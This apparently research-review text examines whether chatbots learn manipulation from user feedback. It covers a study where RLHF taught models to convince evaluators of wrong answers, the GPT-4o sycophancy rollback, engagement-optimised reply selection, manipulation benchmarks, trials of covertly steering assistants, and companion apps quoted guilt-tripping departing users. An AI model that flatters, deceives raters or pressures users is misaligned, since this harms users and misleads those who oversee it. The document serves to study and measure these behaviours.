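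For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of answers and arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check a program with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

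After the model was trained, 35 people hired online judged its answers to the reading questions. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. In the table, approval is the share of answers evaluators judged correct. False acceptance is the share of wrong answers they judged correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

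| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. Wrong answers became harder to spot, even though evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers. In the reading task, the trained models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less, and evaluators more often accepted a wrong answer with complete confidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow and often passed every test the evaluators thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded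 true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

Faults in the training code may explain much of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut each story to under 500 tokens. Using GPT-4o to check the examples, they estimated that about 86–88% then lacked the information needed to answer the question. The code also left the story out of the reward model's input. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to check its answers, so it could only reward persuasive arguments.

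Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories therefore account for most of the gain, but the fall in the original experiment may have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

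They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Wen and colleagues' experiment is still good evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, since real people accepted its wrong answers. But the evidence is weak that this happens in ordinary training, when the model has the information it needs. The original conditions are partly realistic, though, because a user may ask a medical question that the model can't answer well and be unable to check the reply before rating it.

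Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at spotting flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write such code when a trigger appeared. On the model that had learned from the two simplest tests, even the best of several improved versions did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that a planted trigger puts a model into a distinct internal state, which a model that has gradually learned to write plausible but faulty code may lack. A detector's success on planted deception is therefore a poor guide to whether it will find a learned tactic.

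### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues doubt the experiment, but they accept that training on feedback from a product's users has already led a model to mislead people. The best-documented case is probably the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released to ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

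The update's changes, including those to user feedback and memory, had each looked beneficial on their own. The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in its second statement, published on 2 May, that the combined changes had probably weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If so, even a modest preference for flattery in the ratings would have been enough to make the model more sycophantic.

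Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with other people's. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval had also been a reward in training, and an A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings will tend to favour a model trained to earn them, so the test couldn't serve as an independent check.

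OpenAI never established how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, in late April, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the update as an adjustment to the model's default personality. In the second, its "early assessment" was that the changes had caused the problem in combination. It added that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Neither statement includes a comparison of models trained with and without the new reward signal, which would isolate its effect, or a figure for how much sycophancy rose. The episode shows that a company can add user ratings to training and end up with a more sycophantic model despite several layers of testing, but not that the ratings alone would have been enough to cause the change.

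Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain models early. It promised to revise how it uses feedback in training, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI later reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy.

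Live use revealed the problem within a weekend, probably because so many people encountered it, and not just a small group who liked it.

### Choosing replies that bring people back

A long-term measure of satisfaction isn't necessarily safer than a thumbs-up, because people can return to a product out of habit or dependence. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tried to make people return to Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They trained reward models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would press a button to request a different reply. The chatbot then wrote several candidate replies to each message, usually four, and sent the highest-scoring one.

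The researchers compared groups of new users over 30 days. The figures show the change relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't request another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting replies by predicted continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. This is some evidence against the idea that people came back because the chatbot had learned to make leaving difficult. Avoiding replies that users disliked brought more of them back but barely lengthened their conversations. The researchers did not analyse the content of the selected replies, so better stories and emotional pleas could both have contributed.

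The feedback also affected only which of the chatbot's candidate replies was sent, not the chatbot itself. Choosing one reply out of four can make any type of reply at most four times as common. If one candidate in a thousand pleaded with the user to stay, at most four sent messages in a thousand would do so. Training the chatbot on the same reward, which Irvine and colleagues describe as a possible next step, could amplify such pleas much further. Their results show that a company can use people's behaviour to choose replies that increase retention, but not what tactics a chatbot would learn from that reward.

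### Warmth without a reward for approval

Some of the same changes appear in models trained without ratings or rewards. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone, with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

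Warm models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points according to the abstract, but the average rise across four tests of factual and medical knowledge was 7.43 points. When users stated a false belief, warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the message also contained an emotional cue. On questions without an added belief, the gap widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, but was only 5.24 points when they expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

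A control experiment makes it likely that warmth was responsible. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models also refused harmful requests as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed the change, just as one relying on public benchmarks would have missed the changes caused by simulated users.

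Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human writing may link warmth with avoiding hard truths, or that raters may have taught the original models this link by rewarding warmth over correctness. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it started with models that had already been through assistant training. But it does show that the effect can occur without a new approval signal. This matters for the GPT-4o episode because OpenAI was adjusting the model's personality as well as adding thumbs-up ratings.

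The warm models made more mistakes when users were sad, although nothing in the training rewarded them for treating sad users differently. An investigator who found this pattern in conversation logs could easily mistake it for targeting learned from those users' approval.

Developers can also introduce sycophancy through the standards they set for automated graders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from a judge model whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. They chose values likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

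*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that ratings cause sycophancy. It tested checkpoints of three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks, for nine comparisons. After the models had learned to imitate example replies, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, then to 93.5% during a later stage that rewarded verifiable answers.

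These results are good evidence that much sycophancy arises before preference training. They are weaker evidence about ratings from a live product, because the preference training used fixed datasets of paired replies, not thumbs-up ratings from the models' own users. Even if a model is already highly sycophantic, training on ratings could still change when it is sycophantic and with whom, and an average score could miss that change.

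### Apologies, farewells and guilt

Most of this evidence concerns agreement or misplaced confidence, but Sharma and colleagues also recorded unwarranted apologies. They asked five assistants factual questions, then challenged the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, but when challenged it apologised and changed its answer to India.

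An apology prompted by the user's doubt rather than by a mistake fits part of the definition of a strategic apology. But the researchers did not compare these assistants with versions that had not learned from human feedback, so they can't show that the assistants learned the habit from ratings. Yao and colleagues found that base models rarely give in to objections, which makes it plausible that later training contributed, though that training also included imitation. The test used a fixed challenge and did not vary the user's anger, so we can't tell whether the assistants apologised more warmly to people who were more upset.

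The farewells that Han and colleagues observed at Meta come closest to a timed tactic learned from real users. The researchers randomly assigned users to three versions of the model that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts, and each version answered at least a million prompts. With the highest weight, hearts became 28% more common, and the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% with no weight on hearts to 2.0% with a moderate weight and 2.8% with the highest. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

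The model had learned to say goodbye, but it sometimes did so at the wrong time. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat, and it was most likely to repeat its goodbyes when the user's message was unclear. These mistakes helped the researchers notice the problem. They saw no repetitive goodbyes in the moderate version, although it already said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original. Counting the word could therefore reveal the change before it was obvious to someone reading individual conversations, but the investigator would need to know which word to count.

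None of these studies measured guilt induction. Training on hearts may even discourage it, because a plea to stay would spoil a pleasant ending, but a reward for continued conversation, like the one used on Chai, could encourage it. Irvine and colleagues released the conversations and labels they used to train their reward models, so other researchers could check whether users kept talking after such pleas.

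## Tests of existing models with simulated users and with people

Most published tests of manipulation examine the behavior of a finished model. In a benchmark, researchers test many models in the same situations and score their responses. A benchmark can cover thousands of conversations without exposing anyone to harm, but it measures only propensity, because there is no person to influence. A trial with people can also measure efficacy. Researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of an assistant, or to other reading material, and compare how their beliefs and choices change. Trials are slower, usually cover a single model, and have to keep the stakes low for ethical reasons.

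The results of both kinds of test depend heavily on the prompt. Manipulation is requested if the prompt tells the model to use manipulative tactics, encouraged if the prompt gives the model a goal that such tactics would serve, and spontaneous if it does neither. A tactic learned from user feedback would appear spontaneously, since nobody would have written it into the prompt. In nearly all the tests described here, the prompts requested or encouraged manipulation.

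### CogManip

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, divided equally between emotional support, decisions near a legal or moral boundary, civic issues, shopping and life planning. In one scenario, a person close to retirement who cannot afford any loss asks whether to put a pension into bank deposits or a riskier investment product. GPT-4o played the user in each four-turn dialogue, and the tested model wrote private thoughts before each reply. A second copy of GPT-4o read the thoughts and replies, then scored the dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies.

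Three strategies averaged more than 3 points across the 13,000 dialogues. "Sycophancy Feed" means winning trust through flattery or excessive empathy, "Tactical Deception" means claiming to share the user's goals while pursuing another, and "Strategic Sandbagging" means posing as neutral while steering the user. Evasive redefinition, blaming the user's sensitivity and fostering dependence averaged between 2 and 3. The rest averaged below 1, including emotional blackmail, which covers pressure through guilt.

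Two strategies never appeared: defending an error after the user has exposed it, and flatly denying something the user has said happened. Yue and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training penalises such blatant tactics. That fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that assistants tend to back down when challenged, even when they are right. The scenarios may also have offered few opportunities to use them, since an assistant can defend an exposed error only if the user exposes one.

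Strategies also varied by turn in the four-turn dialogues. Evasive redefinition was most common early, fabrication in the middle, and dependence and emotional blackmail near the end. This is some evidence of timing, but the analysis covers only a tactic's position in the dialogue and does not test whether it followed a user's anger or came just before a rating.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest total manipulation scores, each averaging more than 30 out of 150. All four also rank highly on the Arena leaderboard, which Yue and colleagues use as a measure of general capability. But GPT-5.4 ranks above three of them and had a much lower manipulation score, so more capable models aren't always more manipulative. Arena ranks models by users' votes, so the pattern could equally link manipulation with popularity. With so few models, most of them recent, the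 data can't separate the two explanations.

### What the prompt and the judge add to the score

CogManip gave every model it tested a prompt that called it a "dialogue-guiding AI", set a hidden performance target, listed the user's vulnerabilities and told it never to mention the target. Before each reply, the model had to write down which approach it would use to reach the target. The prompt strongly encouraged manipulation, but it didn't request it or name any tactics.

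The prompt also helps explain why Tactical Deception and Strategic Sandbagging scored highest. To detect either strategy, the judge looks for a goal in the model's thoughts that its reply conceals. A model that follows the prompt's instruction to keep its target secret already meets most of this test, so the high scores partly measure how well models follow the prompt.

In a further 4,000 dialogues, Yue and colleagues tested how short instructions of the kind a company could give a model affected DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4. When they told DeepSeek to steer the user, prolong the conversation or increase dependence, its score rose by 0.70 for dependence and 0.36 for emotional blackmail. When they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, the same scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. GPT-5.4's effect on the user hardly changed under either instruction.

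However, the instruction to be objective also raised DeepSeek's scores for Tactical Deception and Strategic Sandbagging. This is unexpected, because a model with no reason to steer the user should conceal less. Yue and colleagues think the increase may reflect cautious wording rather than harmful manipulation. If so, the judge sometimes labels cautious wording as concealment, and ordinary hedging accounts for an unknown part of the scores for these two strategies, which are among the three most common.

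The judge's instructions also push scores up. They include the line "Do not give 0 lightly" and count even one extra sentence of empathy as manipulation if the model planned it. This affects every model, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. Human annotators scored 1,680 of the dialogues, and their scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the judge's, which moderately supports the ranking. The correlation doesn't show whether the judge's scores are too high, because the researchers first rescaled each annotator's scores to the same average and spread.

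CogManip also measures the effect on users with its Manipulation Resistance Index, which runs from 0 (the user gives in) to 1 (the user stays fully independent). Across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, resistance correlated at −0.89 with the total manipulation score. Emotional blackmail was rare but had the strongest correlation of any single strategy, at −0.81, though people may not respond as the simulated users did.

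There are three reasons not to draw that conclusion. The judge scores resistance in the same response as the strategies, and having just listed manipulative moves, it may be more likely to decide that the user gave in. The simulated user's instructions also say that it has a 30–60% chance of wavering when the assistant targets its weaknesses, so the researchers wrote part of the effect into the test. Finally, GPT-4o plays both roles, so any error in how it represents people's responses to guilt could affect both the user's behaviour and the judge's scoring of it. Using a different judge or removing the instruction to waver would be a simple check.

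### DarkBench and the Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation

*DarkBench* (2025), by Kran and colleagues, examines a model's reply to a single message. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as a benchmark of manipulative design patterns such as sneaking, sycophancy and tactics for retaining users. Its prompts invite these patterns without giving the model a covert goal, so the behaviour is closer to spontaneous than in CogManip. Because the test uses only one message, it can't reveal tactics that develop over a conversation. It could detect a plea to keep chatting, for example, but not apologies that grow warmer as the user gets angrier.

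The Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation explicitly tells a model to convince a user of a particular claim. The claims range from cake being better than pie to why the user should join a terrorist group. The prompt doesn't mention manipulative tactics, so the model chooses how to persuade. A judge then decides whether the model tried. In the first results, from August 2025, even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases, although leading models almost always refused direct requests for help with the same crimes.

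The update by Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade users of clearly harmful claims. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always tried, whereas the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 35% of the time. The rate rose and fell across successive Gemini releases without a clear trend.

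Gemini 3 Pro's rate varied with small details of the set-up. It fell to 75% when Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences from the prompt, one describing the task as research and the other telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. The rate was about 90% at the low reasoning setting and about 25% when the model was set to reason at length. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both settings.

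These results are useful for judging whether a propagandist could misuse a model, but much less useful for detecting learned tactics. A model could refuse every harmful request in this evaluation and still flatter users just before they rate it, because the two behaviours have different triggers. And a model that complies with any request to persuade may never pressure users unless asked.

### Trials with 10,101 people

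Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering public policy, personal finance and health. Participants first recorded a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In finance, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. About a third then talked to a model instructed to pursue a covert goal, such as moving them towards the risky fund, by using specific manipulative cues. Another third talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was not told to use the cues and had to avoid deception and invented facts. The control group read cards that favoured one side.

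The researchers therefore requested manipulation in one group and encouraged it in another. After at least five exchanges, participants recorded their view again. The researchers then offered them two actions, one of which cost money. The pairs were signing a petition or donating part of their bonus; consulting a financial adviser or investing the bonus; and consulting a health adviser or giving up some of the bonus for a trial of a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and participants learned this afterwards.

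The table gives the percentage of participants with each result. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least halfway from their starting point to full agreement. "Reversed" covers people who started on the other side and moved to the favoured side. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and cues |
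|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47 | 55* | 56* |
| Policy: view reversed | 31 | 46* | 49* |
| Policy: signed petition | 34 | 39* | 40* |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17 | 42* | 49* |
| Finance: view reversed | 35 | 62* | 65* |
| Finance: sought advice | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52 | 60* | 62* |
| Health: view strengthened | 58 | 50* | 59 |
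| Health: view reversed | 46 | 41 | 55* |
| Health: sought advice | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The model changed views about money far more than views about health, and it changed beliefs more than actions. In health, the model with only a covert goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety rules made the model stick closely to its script on health, and participants did find it repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic. The health cards, which were presented as reviews from a focus group, were also more persuasive than the cards in the other domains.

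Results for participants in India differed significantly from those for participants in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, participants in India were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to take the actions offered. A company that measured only how its model changed Americans' opinions could misjudge the model's effect on Indian users' behaviour.

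The advantage over the cards doesn't measure the effect of manipulation alone. In a conversation, a model can answer questions and respond to doubts, and the researchers suggest that this helped participants engage with the details of the financial task. No group talked to a model that argued openly and honestly for one side, so the study can't separate the effect of discussion from that of a hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy.

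### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

The comparison between the two chatbot groups is better evidence about manipulative cues, since both groups had a conversation. The researchers counted cues only in the policy studies. Asking the chatbot to use cues raised their rate from 8.8% of replies to 30.3%, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the groups. The largest gap was in how often participants reversed their views, at 49% against 46%. That gap could be due to chance, though a modest real effect is still possible.

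Across the three domains, the model instructed to use manipulative cues did significantly better on three of the twelve outcomes. Two of those three were in health, where the other model performed poorly. Propensity to use manipulative cues therefore doesn't reliably predict efficacy, but the trials don't show that the cues never help.

Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other people and institutions. No cue was significantly associated with what participants did. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting, in which case guilt would accompany failure without causing it. Assigning cues at random would show whether they affect belief change.

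The link is probably weak partly because much of the persuasion comes from information. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which factually rich replies were a main reason AI was persuasive. The model that wasn't told to use cues could still offer plenty of facts, selected to favour its side. Counting cues would miss this one-sidedness, and would give a clumsy guilt trip the same weight as a skilful one.

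When a model learns tactics from user feedback, evidence that they are only weakly effective is only partly reassuring. Flattery that changes no one's beliefs can still earn a thumbs-up, so training can make it more common even if it proves ineffective in efficacy trials.

The researchers also had the model talk to simulated participants about policy. Cues appeared in 64.5% of replies when the researchers prompted the model to use them and 22.3% when they gave it only a covert goal, more than twice the rates with people. The difference may come from how simulated participants talk, but the researchers could also use more adversarial prompts because no real person was involved. This is another reason not to treat a benchmark's rates as estimates of how often users encounter such cues.

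In a third set of simulated conversations, the prompt told the model to help the participant reach a decision without favouring a side. This set comes closest to measuring spontaneous manipulation. The cue rate was 1.9%, and some of those cues may be false alarms, since the judge made mistakes on about 5% of even clear examples. The low rate suggests that the prompts caused most of the manipulation in the other conditions.

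### Hidden goals, detectors and warnings

A smaller trial also found that giving a model instructions about tactics added little to the effect of giving it a hidden goal. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to choose between options in imaginary financial or emotional situations before and after talking to GPT-4o. One version of the assistant tried to help, another earned points for steering people towards harmful options, and a third had the same incentive plus a list of psychological strategies.

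In the emotional situations, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden goal alone, 41.5% with the added strategies and 12.8% with the helpful assistant. In the financial situations, the rate was about 60% for both manipulative versions. For the helpful assistant, the paper gives 28.3% in its results and 35.8% in its abstract, but the gap is large either way. Tactics may still have mattered, because the version without the strategy list was also instructed to consider each person's vulnerabilities and may have found similar tactics by itself. When the assistant did have the list, 45.8% of its replies in emotional situations tried to make the person feel good, while 5.1% used a guilt trip.

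*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing detectors could identify the conversations that changed people's minds. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Most talked to a version with a hidden incentive, either harmful or beneficial, and a prompt that supplied manipulative tactics, so the manipulation was requested. People whose assistant had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief.

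Shen and colleagues then applied nine scores from earlier work on detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far a person's belief moved, and that correlation was just 0.14. Models that read the conversation and predicted the person's new belief directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual change. The detectors may still be good at recognising manipulative language, which is what they were designed to do. Some conversations contain such language without changing a belief, and beliefs also change in conversations where a detector finds none.

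Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface called DISARM to test whether people would resist manipulative tactics if they could see them as they happened. After the assistant's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative. Manipulative replies then carry a tag for emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking a reply highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic and explains the hidden incentive it may serve. A separate summary tracks the whole conversation.

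The researchers had 488 people seek advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden goal and a list of tactics to choose from. People moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the assistant's goal without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. The researchers had steered participants towards topics on which they held low and uncertain opinions, and such ratings tend to rise somewhat on a second measurement even without influence. That may inflate the movement in both groups, but it doesn't explain the 12-point difference between them.

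DISARM worked under unusually favourable conditions, because its labels came from the assistant's own record of the tactics it had chosen. When Smith and colleagues tried a language model as the detector, its labels agreed with those of two human annotators little better than chance. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other. Both groups used the same manipulative assistant, so the trial doesn't show how often people would wrongly distrust an honest one. No group received only the general warning, which might have produced much of the benefit without the labels.

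Even with tags on the screen, participants offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages. They challenged the assistant's motives in only 4.6%, and were about six times as likely to argue with what it had said. Searching conversations for complaints such as "you're manipulating me" will therefore miss most cases, including many in which the user is pushing back.

All these trials measured beliefs or preferences immediately after a conversation, so they don't show whether the changes last. Each conversation was also devoted to a single subject, and a hidden goal may have less effect in everyday use, where any one subject may come up only rarely. The results therefore apply better to people who ask a chatbot for advice on a particular decision than to people who use it for many things.

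### What the tests can say about feedback training

People's ratings in these trials suggest what feedback training might reward. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies, participants rated the model's helpfulness at an average of 4.25 out of 5 when it had only a covert goal and 4.24 when it also had instructions to manipulate, so ratings would barely have penalised the extra cues. In Sabour and colleagues' financial situations, 97.5% of people found the neutral assistant helpful, compared with 86.8% for the version with a hidden goal and 78.9% for the one that also had strategies. Manipulation did not raise helpfulness ratings in either trial. But the assistants' goal was to change people's decisions, not to please them, and training on approval would favour whichever tactics people liked.

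The tests can't establish whether feedback has already taught a model such tactics. The trials changed the model's prompt but not its training. The benchmarks compared models that differ in size, data, safety training and much else. Any of these differences could explain CogManip's ranking or the swings between Gemini releases in the Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation. We also can't tell from a model's current score what it scored before feedback training.

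The same tests would be much more informative if a developer ran them on two checkpoints that differed only in their training on user feedback. The prompts would have to leave out the hidden goal, since a strong instruction to steer could mask a small change in spontaneous behaviour. They would also have to resemble the conversations that produced the feedback, because public benchmarks missed harmful changes in models that Williams et al. and Zhang et al. trained on simulated approval.

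Such a comparison would need a large sample. Suppose manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of replies before feedback training, as in Akbulut and colleagues' simulated conversations without a covert goal, and in 3% afterwards. A developer would need about 3,100 independent replies from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual significance level. If the model used the new tactic only with a gameable 2% of users, cues would have to appear in about 57% of its replies to them to produce the same overall rise.

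## Studies of guilt, apology and flattery in chatbots

A benchmark that combines results for many manipulative tactics into one score can hide differences between them. For example, users may keep talking to a chatbot that makes them feel guilty but still give it a thumbs-down, while flattery may earn a thumbs-up without prolonging the conversation. Studies of single tactics give the best evidence of how people respond to each.

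### Guilt when a user says goodbye

The most detailed study of guilt concerns companion apps, whose chatbots play friends or romantic partners. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied what these chatbots write when a user says goodbye. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas explains that a goodbye shows that the user is about to leave, a tempting time to intervene if the app earns money from engagement. About 11–20% of users said goodbye explicitly, depending on the dataset, and on some apps more than half did so after long conversations.

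The researchers tested six commercial apps. In each new conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, 1,200 in total, and two researchers labelled them with almost perfect agreement. None of the conversations involved a human user trying to leave.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The researchers included it as a contrast because it belongs to a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one.

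The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. The rate across all 1,200 replies is 31%. In one place the researchers also write "nearly half", which their counts don't support. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, gives the figure as "over one-third".

A minority of these replies induced guilt in the narrow sense of making the user responsible for the chatbot's supposed feelings. Only one of the six tactics clearly fits, which the researchers call emotional neglect, as in "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" It appeared in 79 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, or about 8%. "You're leaving already?" may also make someone feel guilty, but it doesn't mention the chatbot's feelings. If 11–20% of conversations on these apps include a goodbye, roughly 1–2% would include a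 guilt-inducing reply to it.

Chatbots can also use guilt when a user comes back. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of assistants' behaviour, uses a judge model to detect phrases such as "I thought you forgot about me", which use the person's absence to create an obligation. These phrases count as engagement hooks, along with cliffhangers and open-ended invitations to return, so the total number of hooks would not show how common guilt is.

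### How people respond to guilt

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with 3,458 American adults after exclusions (3,300 in their summary). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. People could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these messages or a neutral reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

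The table lists the results next to the number of times each tactic appeared in the app test. Some replies used more than one tactic.

| Reply to the goodbye | Times found in 1,000 replies from five apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 128 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Claims to be hurt by being left | 79 | 0.93 | 70.0 |
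| Presses the user to answer | 74 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 58 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Describes restraining the user | 50 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 12 | Not tested | Not tested |

The hint "before you go, I want to say one more thing" produced the widely reported increase of up to 14 times. The claim of hurt led people to send about four times as many messages as the neutral farewell did, and had the smallest effect of the five tactics on messages, words and time spent.

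Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving. When the chatbot claimed to be hurt, 54% of those who wrote again answered politely, 21% pushed back and 2% seemed curious. One person reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough" while trying to leave.

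The comparison with a neutral farewell probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation, because the neutral message ended the conversation while most of the manipulative ones invited an answer. An innocent question about the user's plans for the evening might also have drawn another message. A control group that received such a question would show how much of the increase was due to manipulation.

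People also rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed after the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the increase. The guilt-inducing message seems to have worked without making people feel guilty. The researchers had thought this might happen, because guilt usually depends on an established relationship and participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

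A further experiment with 1,160 people found no difference in the effect between 5-minute and 15-minute conversations. But it tested only the hint, so it doesn't show whether guilt becomes more powerful as a relationship develops.

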